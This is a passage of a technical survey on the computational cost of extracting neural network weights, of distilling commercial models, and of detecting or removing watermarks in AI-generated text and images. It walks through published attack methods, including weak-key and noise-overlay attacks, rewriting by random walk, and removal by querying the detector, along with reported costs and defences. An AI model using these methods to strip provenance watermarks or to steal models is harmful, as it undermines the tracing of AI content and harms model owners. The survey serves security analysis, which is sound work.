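output = 5 × max(2x + 6y − 8, 0) + 2 × max(x − y + 3, 0)

The attacker knows the form of this expression but none of the eight numbers in it. They start by setting y to 0 and varying x. The output rises by 2 per unit near x = 0 and by 12 per unit near x = 10, so a neuron must switch somewhere in between. They check the slope at the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat until they have narrowed the kink down to x = 4.

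At that point, the attacker compares the slopes on either side of the kink. The slope along x jumps by 10, and the slope along y jumps by 30, from −2 to 28. The other neuron contributes the same amount on both sides and cancels out, so the switching neuron's weights for x and y are in the ratio 1 to 3. Its total is zero at x = 4, y = 0, so if the weights are taken as 1 and 3, the bias is −4. The attacker now has x + 3y − 4, which is half the true total, and can correct for this by doubling the neuron's output weight.

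The sign is still unknown. The neuron could be max(x + 3y − 4, 0) or max(−x − 3y + 4, 0), and both produce the same kink because they differ only by a straight line. To find the sign, the attacker recovers the second neuron's weights in the same way, then moves so that only the first neuron's total changes. Changing x and y by the same amount works because it keeps x − y, and therefore the second neuron's total, constant. Going from (4, 0) to (5, 1) raises the output from 14 to 54, while going from (4, 0) to (3, −1) leaves it at 14, so the neuron is max(x + 3y − 4, 0).

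Once the attacker knows both hidden neurons, the network's output is a weighted sum of quantities the attacker can compute, so solving a few linear equations gives the remaining weights. In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, computes its output for any input, and repeats the procedure on the next layer.

### The cost of the 2020 attack

The largest network in the 2020 experiments recognised handwritten digits and had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters (weights and biases). The attack took less than an hour and about 3 million queries (2^21.5), or about 30 per parameter. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 × 10^-8. A network with a quarter as many hidden neurons took about a fifth as many queries, so the number of queries grows only a little faster than the size of the network.

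Depth was a bigger obstacle. The attacker measured slopes by taking tiny steps, which limited the accuracy of the first layer's weights to about one part in a million. The error grew a hundredfold in the second layer, which was enough to prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and his co-authors solved this with a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits.

They had no general solution for the signs. The test in the example works only if the attacker can change one neuron's total while keeping the others in its layer constant, which is usually impossible deep in a network. When it is impossible, the attacker has to try every combination of signs in the layer, and each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations. The largest network they extracted with more than one hidden layer had only 4,020 parameters.

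### Replacing the search for signs

A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 possible combinations of signs, as many as there are AES-256 keys. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for determining each neuron's sign separately.

Their main method, the "neuron wiggle", starts at a kink and changes the input slightly in the direction that moves the target neuron's total the most, then in the opposite direction. The neuron passes the change forward only in the direction that turns it on, so the output should change more on that side. Other neurons also move a little and can hide the difference, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 kinks and takes a majority vote.

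The test network classified CIFAR-10 images and had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, with 1.25 million parameters in total. The wiggle gave the right sign for 2,038 of the 2,048 neurons, and the program had marked all ten mistakes as uncertain. With faster methods for the first two layers and the last, finding all the signs would take about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. That would cost about $5 at the price of the rented processors in the DES search.

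Thirty minutes on 256 cores is about 2^50 clock cycles. Even if checking a combination of signs took a single cycle, the new method reduced the work by more than 200 bits. At half a bit a year, cheaper hardware would take four centuries to achieve the same reduction.

This tested sign recovery alone. The attack first has to find the weights up to sign, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues relied on the 2020 method for that without running it on the CIFAR-10 network. A few wrong signs can also ruin the recovery of later layers. The team expected to fix them by testing more kinks, but later work by Foerster and others found that extra kinks often don't help and recommended guessing the doubtful signs instead (discussed in Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*). If a tenth of the signs in a 256-neuron layer are doubtful, that leaves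 about 2^26 combinations, which a computer can try.

### Attacks that see only the predicted class

All these attacks need the network's exact numerical scores. Many services return only the most likely class, such as "dog" or "car", which researchers call the hard-label setting. With ten classes, each answer carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and the attacker can't measure a slope.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) described the first attack in this setting. The attack extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours on one core, but these networks had at most four hidden neurons, each with very many inputs. More neurons would have required another exponential search for signs.

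Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) avoided that search in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* by studying the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes from one class to another. The boundary is flat except where it bends because a neuron switches on or off.

The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point on the boundary between the labels. They then follow the boundary until it bends and measure its direction on both sides of the bend. If inputs had three dimensions, the surface where a first-layer neuron switches on or off would be a plane, and each bend would give one line in it. Two different lines determine the plane, so two bends from the same first-layer neuron are enough to recover its weights up to scale and sign. Deeper neurons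 may need more bends, because inactive neurons in the previous layer hide some of their weights.

To find the neuron's sign, the attacker follows the boundary away from the bend in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. The distance is usually shorter on the side where the neuron is on, because the neuron then contributes to changes in the later layers. As before, the attacker takes a majority vote over many such measurements.

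The target was another CIFAR-10 network, with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. The computation ran on an ordinary multi-core server with GPUs, whereas the earlier hard-label attack would have taken about 2^256 steps. The method needs many queries, though. With 3,072 inputs, measuring the boundary's direction takes 3,071 searches. At 40 queries per search, measuring both sides of one bend takes about 250,000 queries, and measuring two bends for each of the 832 neurons would take about 400 million.

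The experiment was also less realistic than these figures suggest. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that, for trained networks, the sign-finding program read the network's internal values instead of working from its answers. A real attacker would have to estimate those values from noisy measurements. Carlini's team later carried out the whole attack using only labels, but on a network with artificially constructed weights.

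### Neurons that never switch off

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (October 2025), Ito, Miura and Todo challenged the claim that the hard-label attack takes polynomial time. The attack can recover a neuron only after it has been observed switching on or off. The researchers found that trained networks contain neurons that are almost always on, and that the number of queries needed to observe one switching off grows exponentially with depth. For example, if each extra layer halved the chance of observing a switch, a neuron 20 layers deeper would take about a million times as many queries.

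A neuron that is always off doesn't hinder the attack, because it never affects the output. One that is always on affects every later layer, so leaving out its weights introduces errors that stop the attack. Earlier researchers knew about such neurons but considered them rare. Canales-Martínez and his co-authors had found none that were always on in their trained network.

Ito and his co-authors also proposed a remedy. A neuron that never switches off passes on a plain weighted sum of its inputs, which becomes part of the totals in the next layer. The attacker can recover the neuron's effect from kinks in that layer, which are easier to find. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the neuron stays on. Their objection therefore applies to the 2024 method and doesn't show that hard-label extraction must be exponential.

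Their 2026 paper combines this remedy with a more efficient test for signs. At each bend, the attacker already knows the direction of the boundary on both sides, and the test measures how closely the neuron's weights line up with each direction. Over many bends, the results vary more on the side where the neuron is on. The test needs no new queries and usually takes about 50 bends, while the older method takes 100 to 1,000. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers.

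Ito and colleagues used these methods to extract trained networks from their labels alone, which they believe nobody had done before for deep networks. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified images of digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

| Attack | Answers used | Largest network | Parameters | Result |
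|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Exact scores | 1 hidden layer, 128 neurons | 100,480 | Full copy in under an hour |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Exact scores | 8 hidden layers, 2,048 neurons | 1.25 million | Signs only, 30 minutes on 256 cores |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels, plus internal values for signs | 4 hidden layers, 832 neurons | 935,370 | Weights recovered on one server |
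| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels only | 6 hidden layers, 96 neurons | About 14,000, if it takes all 784 pixels | Over 98% agreement |

### Unknown architectures and other activation functions

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) shows how to recover both along with the weights. The attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and runs part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is three too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in three zeros. The method needs exact scores.

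Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did the same for convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at many positions in an image. They used the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights to work out how large that set is and how far it moves at each step. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, from scores or labels, with only a few extra queries. Hiding a network's architecture therefore adds little protection against these attacks.

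Weights are harder to recover from networks that use other activation functions. PReLU multiplies negative totals by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero, so the output changes on both sides of a kink and the older sign tests fail or weaken. Chen and colleagues found new tests that recover the sign and the slope together. Their attack runs on a single core and also works when a service returns only the probabilities of the top few classes.

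The working draft *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) adapts the hard-label attack to Leaky ReLU, which uses a fixed slope for negative totals. On the largest artificial network, the attack recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer, compared with none when the network used ReLU, but the program had access to the network's internal values and true weights. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the finished copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of the labels.

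A hard-label attacker collects a mixture of bends from all the neurons and must work out which ones belong to the same neuron. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) introduced simpler tests for this step that make extraction several orders of magnitude faster. Even a thousandfold speedup equals the gain from 20 years of falling hardware prices.

### Why these attacks don't reach language models

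The largest of these networks has about a million parameters, and a large language model can have a million times as many. Canales-Martínez and his co-authors listed text inputs and transformers, the type of network behind language models, among the problems they had not solved. An attacker can brighten a pixel by a millionth but can't change a word by such a small amount. Many language models also use smooth activation functions, which have no kinks for an attacker to find.

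Low precision is another barrier. The attacks generally assume 64-bit arithmetic, but language models usually run with 16 bits or fewer, and rounding at that precision often hides the effect of a tiny step. A service that returns only text also provides no scores to measure.

Suppose somebody solved all these problems and the attack still needed 30 queries per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would take 30 trillion queries. At a thousandth of a cent each, they would cost $300 million. Finishing within a year would mean sending nearly a million queries a second, which the model's owner would probably notice.

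### Recovering one layer of a production model

In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered part of some commercial language models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). They targeted the last layer, which converts an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer is a single matrix with no activation function, so the attack doesn't depend on kinks.

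If the internal list has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each answer contains 50,000 scores that depend on only 1,024 unknowns. An attacker who collects the scores for several thousand prompts will find that every list of scores is a combination of just 1,024 of those lists, which reveals the model's internal width. The attacker can also recover the matrix from the same data, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

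The services didn't return all the scores, but some returned the top few and let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers could raise each token's score in turn, enough to put it among the top few, and then calculate its original score.

Researchers recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The models' internal widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. After they warned OpenAI and Google, both companies made changes to their services that made the attack harder. The cost had depended mainly on which scores the services returned, so the providers could raise it without changing their models. The method doesn't extend to earlier layers.

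### Distillation

Distillation trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. The copier doesn't need exact scores, kinks or the original's architecture, and the new model can differ in size and type. But the copier gets similar behaviour, not the original weights. As Biswas and colleagues explain, two networks can agree on every test input and still have different weights. Distillation therefore gives an attacker less than a stolen weight file would, but it may be enough for a competitor.

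An early example was Alpaca, which a Stanford team released in March 2023. They bought 52,000 example answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and spent less than $100 training a small Meta model on them. Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such copies picked up the original's style but gained little ability on tasks that were rare in their training examples. Anyone who wants a copy with broad ability therefore has to collect answers to a broad range of questions.

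AI companies disclosed much larger efforts in February 2026. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might also be typical of an ordinary customer. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make its Gemini models output their full reasoning. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

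Outsiders can't check these figures, which come from companies that want to protect their products. The companies also can't observe how much the answers improved the competitors' models.

Such a campaign might cost roughly $500,000, about a two-thousandth of the cost of the $1 billion model in the earlier example. If each of the 16 million exchanges returned 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $480,000. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training once on those answers would take about 6 × 10^21 operations for a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token. That is about 4,300 hours on one modern GPU, or $15,000 at the price in Lu's factoring record. The estimate excludes failed experiments, staff and the cost of the capable model that the copier has to start from.

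### Why distillation has no security level in bits

An imperfect copy of a model can still be useful, unlike a nearly correct key, so an estimate of the queries and computation needed for distillation is meaningful only if it specifies how good the copy must be. A copier who wants to match the original at programming needs far more answers than one who only wants similar customer-service replies. Researchers therefore report the copy's performance on a particular test along with the number of queries and the amount of training computation.

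Cheaper hardware reduces the cost of training a copy, but the original model's owner sets the price of its answers and can hide its reasoning. Competition may still push that price down, and copiers can get around query limits by using more accounts. The owner can't take back answers that copiers have already collected, and copiers can use them again to train a better model when computing gets cheaper.

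## How much computation does it take to detect or remove a watermark?

A watermark's secret key can be millions of bits long and still give little protection. For one family of watermarks built on cryptography, an attacker with the public key can detect the signal with as few as 2^22 operations, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Removing the signal by cryptanalysis takes at most about 2^74 operations. An attacker can also have another AI model rewrite the content, which requires no key and costs less as AI models become cheaper to run. A longer key does little to make any of these attacks harder, because the length of a text limits how much hidden signal it can carry.

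### How a watermark gets into text and images

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermarking program uses a key to influence the random choice, so that someone with the key can later check whether a text's tokens follow the expected pattern.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from a long list of random numbers, called a latent, and refine it step by step into a picture. The watermark determines whether each number is positive or negative. To check an image, the detector runs the process approximately in reverse and reads the signs of the starting numbers.

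Designers want the detector to raise very few false alarms (soundness), the signal to survive edits (robustness), and watermarked output to look the same as ordinary output to anyone without the key (undetectability). Robustness and undetectability conflict. Encrypted bits look random, but a few changes can make them undecipherable. An error-correcting code survives changes because it contains redundancy, which normally gives it a visible structure.

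A pseudorandom error-correcting code is meant to make a watermark hard to detect without the key and hard to remove. Its codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after some bits have changed. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced these codes in 2024 and gave a construction based on sparse parity checks.

### How the parity-check code works

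A parity check is a set of positions in the codeword that always contain an even number of ones. It is sparse if it has only a few positions. Below, n is the length of the codeword in bits and t is the number of positions in each check.

To generate the keys, the developer chooses many secret checks, each covering t random positions. They then build a table of bits, G, with n rows and g columns, so that the t rows matching each check add up to zero, where adding two bits means taking their exclusive-or. The developer also chooses a random n-bit string, z. The public key consists of G and z, and the secret key consists of the checks and z.

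To make a codeword, the program picks a random seed s of g bits, adds up the columns of G that the seed selects, flips a small random share of the bits, and adds z:

codeword = Gs + e + z

Here e is the noise, with a one wherever the program flipped a bit. Without the noise, Gs would pass every secret check.

To detect the watermark, the key holder adds z again, which cancels it, and counts how many checks fail. About half fail for unrelated text. If a fraction p of the codeword's bits are wrong, each check passes with probability

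(1 + (1 − 2p)^t) / 2

With 10% of the bits wrong, 76% of checks pass when t is 3, but only 52% pass when t is 14. For a codeword of 2^17 (131,072) bits, the detector has about 130,000 checks and reports a watermark if at least 55% pass. It would detect the watermark when t is 3 but miss it when t is 14.

The program embeds the codeword in a text by writing each token in binary and choosing its bits one at a time. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. If the codeword has a 1 there, the program raises the chance to 60%, and if it has a 0, the program lowers the chance to zero. Since ones and zeros are equally common in codewords, the average chance is still 30% and the text looks normal. The chosen bit agrees with the codeword 80% of the time. But if the model gives a 1 only a 1% chance, the bit agrees 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, so predictable text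 can hold very little of a watermark.

### Three attacks on the code

Wang, Wang and colleagues describe their December 2025 paper, *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, as the first cryptanalysis of these codes. Their attacks all assume that the attacker has the public key, which a developer might publish so that others can add the watermark but only the holder of the secret key can detect it.

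| Attack | Goal | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Key recovery | Detect the watermark | g × α × C(n/2, t/2) |
| Weak key | Detect the watermark | n × g / P |
| Noise overlay | Remove the watermark | n³ / (1 − ρ)^g |

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and t/2 is rounded up. The factor α is below 1 because the attacker needs only a few of the secret checks. P is the chance that a key is weak, and ρ is the largest share of wrong bits the detector tolerates.

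In the key-recovery attack, the attacker looks for rows of G that add up to zero. With t = 4 and n = 2^17, there are about 2^63 sets of four rows. To avoid trying them all, the attacker adds up pairs of rows from the top half of G and pairs from the bottom half, sorts both lists of sums, and looks for matches. A match gives four rows that add up to zero, which is a secret check. About 10 million sums from each half are enough to find a match, and the search takes 2^29 operations. The attacker can then test whether suspect texts pass the recovered checks more than half the time.

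The weak-key attack exploits the way existing programs generate G. The text version fills the first hundredth of G with random rows and makes each remaining row by adding t − 1 of them. With t = 3 and n = 2^17, it has about 860,000 pairs to choose from and 130,000 rows to fill, so it uses many pairs more than once. Rows made from the same pair are identical, so the matching positions in every codeword agree except for noise. With 10% noise they agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% in ordinary text.

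Nearly all keys are weak when t is 3 or 4, but only about 7% are when t is 5, and about one in 2^69 are when t is 14. The formula for the attack's computation includes searching many keys for a weak one. The attack is therefore much less useful to someone targeting one particular developer than to someone who would accept any developer's key.

The noise overlay attack exploits the way random edits partly cancel out. If 20% of the bits are already wrong and someone flips another 20% at random, some of the flips correct earlier errors, and only 32% end up wrong. An attacker who knows where the errors are can avoid them and reach 40%, which may be more than the detector can tolerate. To find the errors, the attacker guesses that g positions are error-free, solves for the seed, and compares the resulting codeword with the text, repeating this until a guess is right.

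The table shows how much computation each attack takes, in bits. The figures for text use n = 2^17, and those for images use n = 2^14. The claimed level is the security that the designers' parameters are supposed to provide.

| Content | t | Claimed level | Key recovery | Weak key | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 | 48 | 21 | 23 | 72 |
| Text | 5 | 78 | 37 | 27 | 74 |
| Text | 8 | 121 | 59 | 51 | 74 |
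| Text | 11 | 162 | 80 | 73 | 74 |
| Text | 14 | 202 | 100 | 94 | 73 |
| Image | 3 | 39 | 22 | 23 | 57 |
| Image | 5 | 63 | 34 | 40 | 51 |
| Image | 7 | 86 | 45 | 56 | 49 |

The image scheme has less than 46 bits of security against key recovery at every setting. Wang and colleagues calculate that the text scheme has at most 75 bits of security against removal for any code length up to 2^17, close to the roughly 74 bits for factoring RSA-260. An attacker has to repeat the removal attack for every text, because each has its own seed and noise, but only has to recover the secret checks once to expose every text made with that key.

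The removal figures for text are probably too high. With t = 14, the n³ in the formula accounts for 51 of the 73 bits, and it represents the work of solving a large system of equations after each guess. But the seed has only g unknown bits, 202 in this case, so about g equations should be enough to find it. Replacing n³ with g³ reduces the work to about 2^45 operations, which an eight-core desktop could do in about an hour. This is a rough estimate from the formula, and the attack has not been tested.

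### Tests on DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues tried both detection attacks on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model and on Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each setting, they generated 128 keys and made 16 texts or images with each. The texts were 1,024 tokens long, which gave codewords of 18,432 bits.

| Attack | Content | t | Keys the attack worked on | Watermarks recognised | False alarms |
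|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key recovery | Text | 3 | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| Key recovery | Text | 4 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Weak key | Text | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Weak key | Text | 4 | 63% | 59% | 10% |
| Key recovery | Image | 3 | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Key recovery | Image | 4 | 79% | 66% | 4% |
| Weak key | Image | 3 | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Weak key | Image | 4 | 2.3% | 100% | 0% |

The 61% detection rate for text reflects the chosen threshold more than the watermark's strength. About 20% of the bits recovered from the texts were wrong, so each check should pass 60.8% of the time, barely above the 60% of checks that had to pass for the attack to report a watermark. With a slightly lower threshold, the attack would have detected more watermarks.

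Reading an image's starting numbers requires a copy of the generator's networks, which a company may keep secret. The attacks still worked with other versions of Stable Diffusion. Key recovery recognised 95% of the watermarks with version 2.0 and 61% with the older version 1.5.

To remove the watermarks, the researchers changed the pixel values of 100 watermarked images. This removed 67% of the watermarks when each value could change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, 89% when the limit was 12, and 96% when it was 16. The released code starts this test from data saved while generating the images, so the test apparently measured the editing and not the search for the noise.

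The tests didn't cover removal on text, because the watermarked text was already too poor to judge. The watermark needs many tokens for which the model has several plausible choices. Raising the model's temperature setting provides more of them by making unlikely tokens more common. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the developer's own detector couldn't find the watermark. At 1.4 it detected 60% of the watermarked texts, but the text kept switching between languages. The attacks used a temperature of 1.8, at which the text was nearly unreadable. The tests confirm that the attacks work on the code, but this text watermark was impractical even without an attack.

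Later designs may need less unpredictability in the text. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) describes a scheme that requires only one bit of unpredictability in a fixed share of the tokens, however large the vocabulary. The watermark can survive even if almost half the tokens are randomly replaced, assuming that solving a standard problem about noisy equations is hard enough.

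Such text limits how robust a watermark can be. If a model writes a long string of "Zero" and "One" with equal probability, an editor who may change half the words can turn it into about half of all possible strings. The detector must then either miss some of those edited strings or raise a false alarm on about half of all random ones. Mazor and colleagues also discuss the "emoji attack", in which a user asks the model to put an emoji after every token and then deletes the emojis. Their scheme can cope with this simple version, but it is less clear how to handle emojis in random places.

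### Why a longer key doesn't help

With t = 3 and n = 2^17, the secret checks take up about 6.6 million bits, but the watermark has just 21 bits of security against key recovery. This is because the attacker can find the checks one at a time and needs only a few.

Longer checks (larger t) are harder to find, but they are also more likely to include a wrong bit, so the detector tolerates fewer errors. It can handle errors in 26% of the bits when t = 3, but only 7% when t = 14. Fewer errors also make error-free positions easier to guess in the noise overlay attack. The computation needed to remove the watermark therefore stays at about 73 bits whatever t is.

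The other option is a longer codeword, which requires a longer text. Wang and colleagues calculate that a code length of 2^24 gives at most 122 bits of security against removal, so 128 bits would require a longer code. They put the longest model outputs at 2^15 tokens, which at a generous 32 bits per token gives a code length of 2^20, one-sixteenth of 2^24. To carry one watermark with 128-bit security, the model would have to write more than 524,000 tokens, or roughly 390,000 words. Most texts people want to check, such as essays and news articles, are hundreds of times shorter.

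Increasing the code length from 2^17 to 2^24 makes the text 128 times as long but adds only about 49 bits of security against removal.

The researchers propose three kinds of repair:

- **Key generation.** The program chooses the secret checks first and then calculates G from them, which makes weak keys vanishingly rare. Generating a key takes about n³ steps instead of n², but the developer only has to do it once.
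- **Longer checks and codewords.** About 128 bits against key recovery requires t = 15 with a code length of 2^20, or smaller t with much longer codewords. By the decoder's formula, the first combination tolerates only about 8% wrong bits. The DeepSeek texts had 20% before anyone edited them.
- **More noise in images.** The image scheme adds very little noise, which makes the errors easy to find. It also has a decoding step that works only with small t, and Wang and colleagues recommend dropping it.

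Only the new key generation fully stops the attack it addresses. Image codewords can't grow much either, since the largest latent the researchers consider has 2^16 numbers. The researchers still think practical image watermarks may be possible, with weaker guarantees of undetectability.

### Removing a watermark by rewriting

An attacker can ignore the code and change the content until the signal is gone. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without significantly reducing the quality of the content.

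The attacker needs one program that makes small random changes to an answer and another that judges the answer's quality. They start with a watermarked answer, make a change, keep it if the answer is still good enough, and repeat. This process is a random walk among the acceptable answers to the prompt.

The proof assumes that the walk can reach all of these acceptable answers and that, after enough steps, its position no longer depends on where it started. The walk then ends at a random acceptable answer, and the probability of each one depends on the prompt and the kind of edits but not on the watermark key. The proof also assumes that the detector rarely flags text unrelated to the key, so it will usually miss the rewritten answer.

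Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three existing watermarks for language models and on others for models that handle images, and it removed all of them with only minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to meet as models get better at making and judging changes.

The main objection is that real edits may not behave like the walk in the theorem. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) re-examines the result on these grounds. A text may keep traces of the original after hundreds of small changes, and removing them all could take far too many steps to be practical. The judge also makes mistakes, and if it often accepts changes that make the text slightly worse, a long walk ends in a bad text. These problems affect how much computation removal takes and how well the result reads, but they don't invalidate the proof. However, an attacker doesn't need to remove every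 trace of the original and can stop as soon as the detector misses the watermark.

The cost of this attack is

number of steps × tokens per step × price per token

Suppose a 1,000-token text needs 500 changes, and making and judging each change uses 2,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price in the earlier distillation example, the attack costs $15. Running a small model at home could be much cheaper. Lengthening the watermark key doesn't raise the cost, because the key doesn't appear in the formula. A longer text needs more changes, and each change uses more tokens because there is more text to read, so the cost might grow as the square of the text's length.

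This cost falls when hardware gets cheaper or when a smaller model can do the same job. If the price of running a good enough model fell by a factor of three each year, the $15 attack would cost 19 cents after four years, and the watermark would lose 1.6 bits of security a year.

The attack is most useful to someone whose own model can edit and judge text but can't write as well as the watermarked one. Anyone with an equally good unwatermarked model could use that instead.

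### Why ordinary cryptography can't supply the code

Designers would prefer to build pseudorandom codes from well-tested parts such as AES. In June 2025, Garg, Gunn and Wang proved in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* that this won't work if a constant share of the bits can be wrong and the designer uses the parts as black boxes, without relying on how they work inside. The result covers almost every general-purpose cryptographic tool, including public-key encryption.

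The difficulty already appears in a simple design that works when errors are rare. The codeword has many blocks, each with a random string followed by a scrambled version of it that only the key holder can compute. The detector looks for one block whose two halves still match.

With 128-bit halves, each block has 256 bits. If 1% of the bits are wrong, about one block in 13 survives intact, which is more than enough to detect the watermark. If 10% are wrong, only about one in 500 billion survives. Shorter blocks survive more often, but with 10-bit halves there are only 1,024 possible random strings, so the same blocks would keep recurring and anyone could notice this without the key.

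Garg and colleagues showed that no design avoids this. In their proof, the encoder and detector share a secret random function. The function helps only if both look up the same value, and the detector has to work out which value to look up from a damaged codeword. Random errors spread its choice over many values, unless the right value is one that a large share of all strings lead to. There are few such values, so the designer could store them in the key and drop the function. Without the function, no code can look random to an attacker with unlimited computing power.

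The theorem still allows pseudorandom codes such as the parity-check construction, which relies on the particular structure of the problem it is built on. But it means that the long record of failed attacks on AES can't be used as evidence that a watermark is secure. According to Garg and colleagues, every known code that tolerates a constant error rate either relies on newly invented hardness assumptions or can be attacked in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. A new idea could therefore weaken these codes suddenly, as Claude's attack weakened HAWK.

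### Image watermarks with a proof against removal

*Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that a watermark can be undetectable and still easy to remove. In the image schemes above, each codeword bit is the sign of one number in the latent. An attacker who recovers the latent can flip the signs of the numbers closest to zero, which changes the image very little. Flipping 10% of the signs this way takes about a seventh of the distortion that random noise would need, and in some settings a fifteenth. The attacker needs no key and hardly any computation beyond recovering the latent.

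Lee and colleagues proposed hiding the signs with a secret rotation. The program treats the latent as a point in 16,384-dimensional space and rotates it, so an attacker no longer knows which changes would flip a bit. They proved that an attacker who sees only watermarked images can then do no better than adding random noise.

That proof doesn't cover an attacker who can use the detector. In October 2026, Lee and Chang broke the defence using only the detector's yes-or-no answers (*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*). The attacker adds different random noise to many copies of a watermarked latent, sends them to the detector, and keeps the noise patterns that made it miss the watermark. These patterns point slightly more often in the directions that flip bits, and a standard statistical method can extract those directions.

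For Stable Diffusion 2.1, recovering the directions took 268 million queries (2^28) and about 23 hours on five GPUs. The recovered directions were close enough to the true ones to expose the hidden signs. On a public detector charging a thousandth of a cent per query, the attack would cost about $2,700. The attacker pays this once and can then remove the watermark from any image made with the same rotation, with little further computation. The threat is realistic because companies are opening their detectors to the public. Lee and Chang point to Google, which lets people check for its SynthID watermark, and to Anthropic, which has announced a detection service for its text watermarks.

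Their replacement uses a new rotation for every image. The program picks a random number and hides it in half of the latent with a pseudorandom code. That number determines a one-time rotation for the other half, and a fixed secret rotation then mixes the two halves. The detector undoes the fixed rotation, reads the number, undoes the one-time rotation, and checks whether the remaining signs match those expected from the key.

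The half with the one-time rotation tolerates fewer errors. It therefore fails first when an attacker adds too much noise, so the detector's answers reveal almost nothing about the fixed rotation. The attacker may still learn which directions belong to which half and put all their noise into one half, making the same total amount of noise √2 times as strong in each of those directions. Lee and Chang prove that an efficient attacker can do at most negligibly better than someone who adds random noise with a √2 times larger noise limit.

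The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The pseudorandom code and the generators of random-looking bits and rotations are secure. The tests used an existing implementation of the code for image watermarks. The attacks by Wang and colleagues on such codes need a public key, which this scheme doesn't publish.
- The attacker sends all queries to the detector in one batch. Lee and Chang outline how someone who adapts each query to earlier answers could probably recover one image's rotation and then the fixed one. They leave a defence against this to future work, and suggest that services limit the number of queries per account in the meantime.
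- The attacker makes a limited change to the latent. The proof says nothing about a rewritten image that looks just as good but has a very different latent.

This proof and the impossibility theorem can both be true because of the last condition. Zhang and colleagues allow any change that preserves quality, however far it moves the latent. In Lee and Chang's tests, the watermark survived one attack of this kind, which adds noise and has a diffusion model redraw the image, but a different redrawing method might succeed.

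### Watermarks on content already published

Published content keeps its old watermark, so repairing the key generation doesn't protect it. Someone who recovers an old key's secret checks can recognise texts made with that key years earlier. Wang and colleagues note that watermarks may contain user identifiers and timestamps, so a broken watermark could threaten the privacy of people who assumed only the developer could read it.

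Cheaper computing makes this more likely as the content ages. A text watermark with t = 11 and the repaired key generation has about 80 bits of security against key recovery. The first section's attacker with a million machines can do about 2^75 operations in a year. If computing gets cheaper by half a bit a year, the same budget will cover about 2^80 operations a year after ten years. That is enough to recover the key, and copies of the text may still be online.

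## What protects the answers to an evaluation, and for how long?

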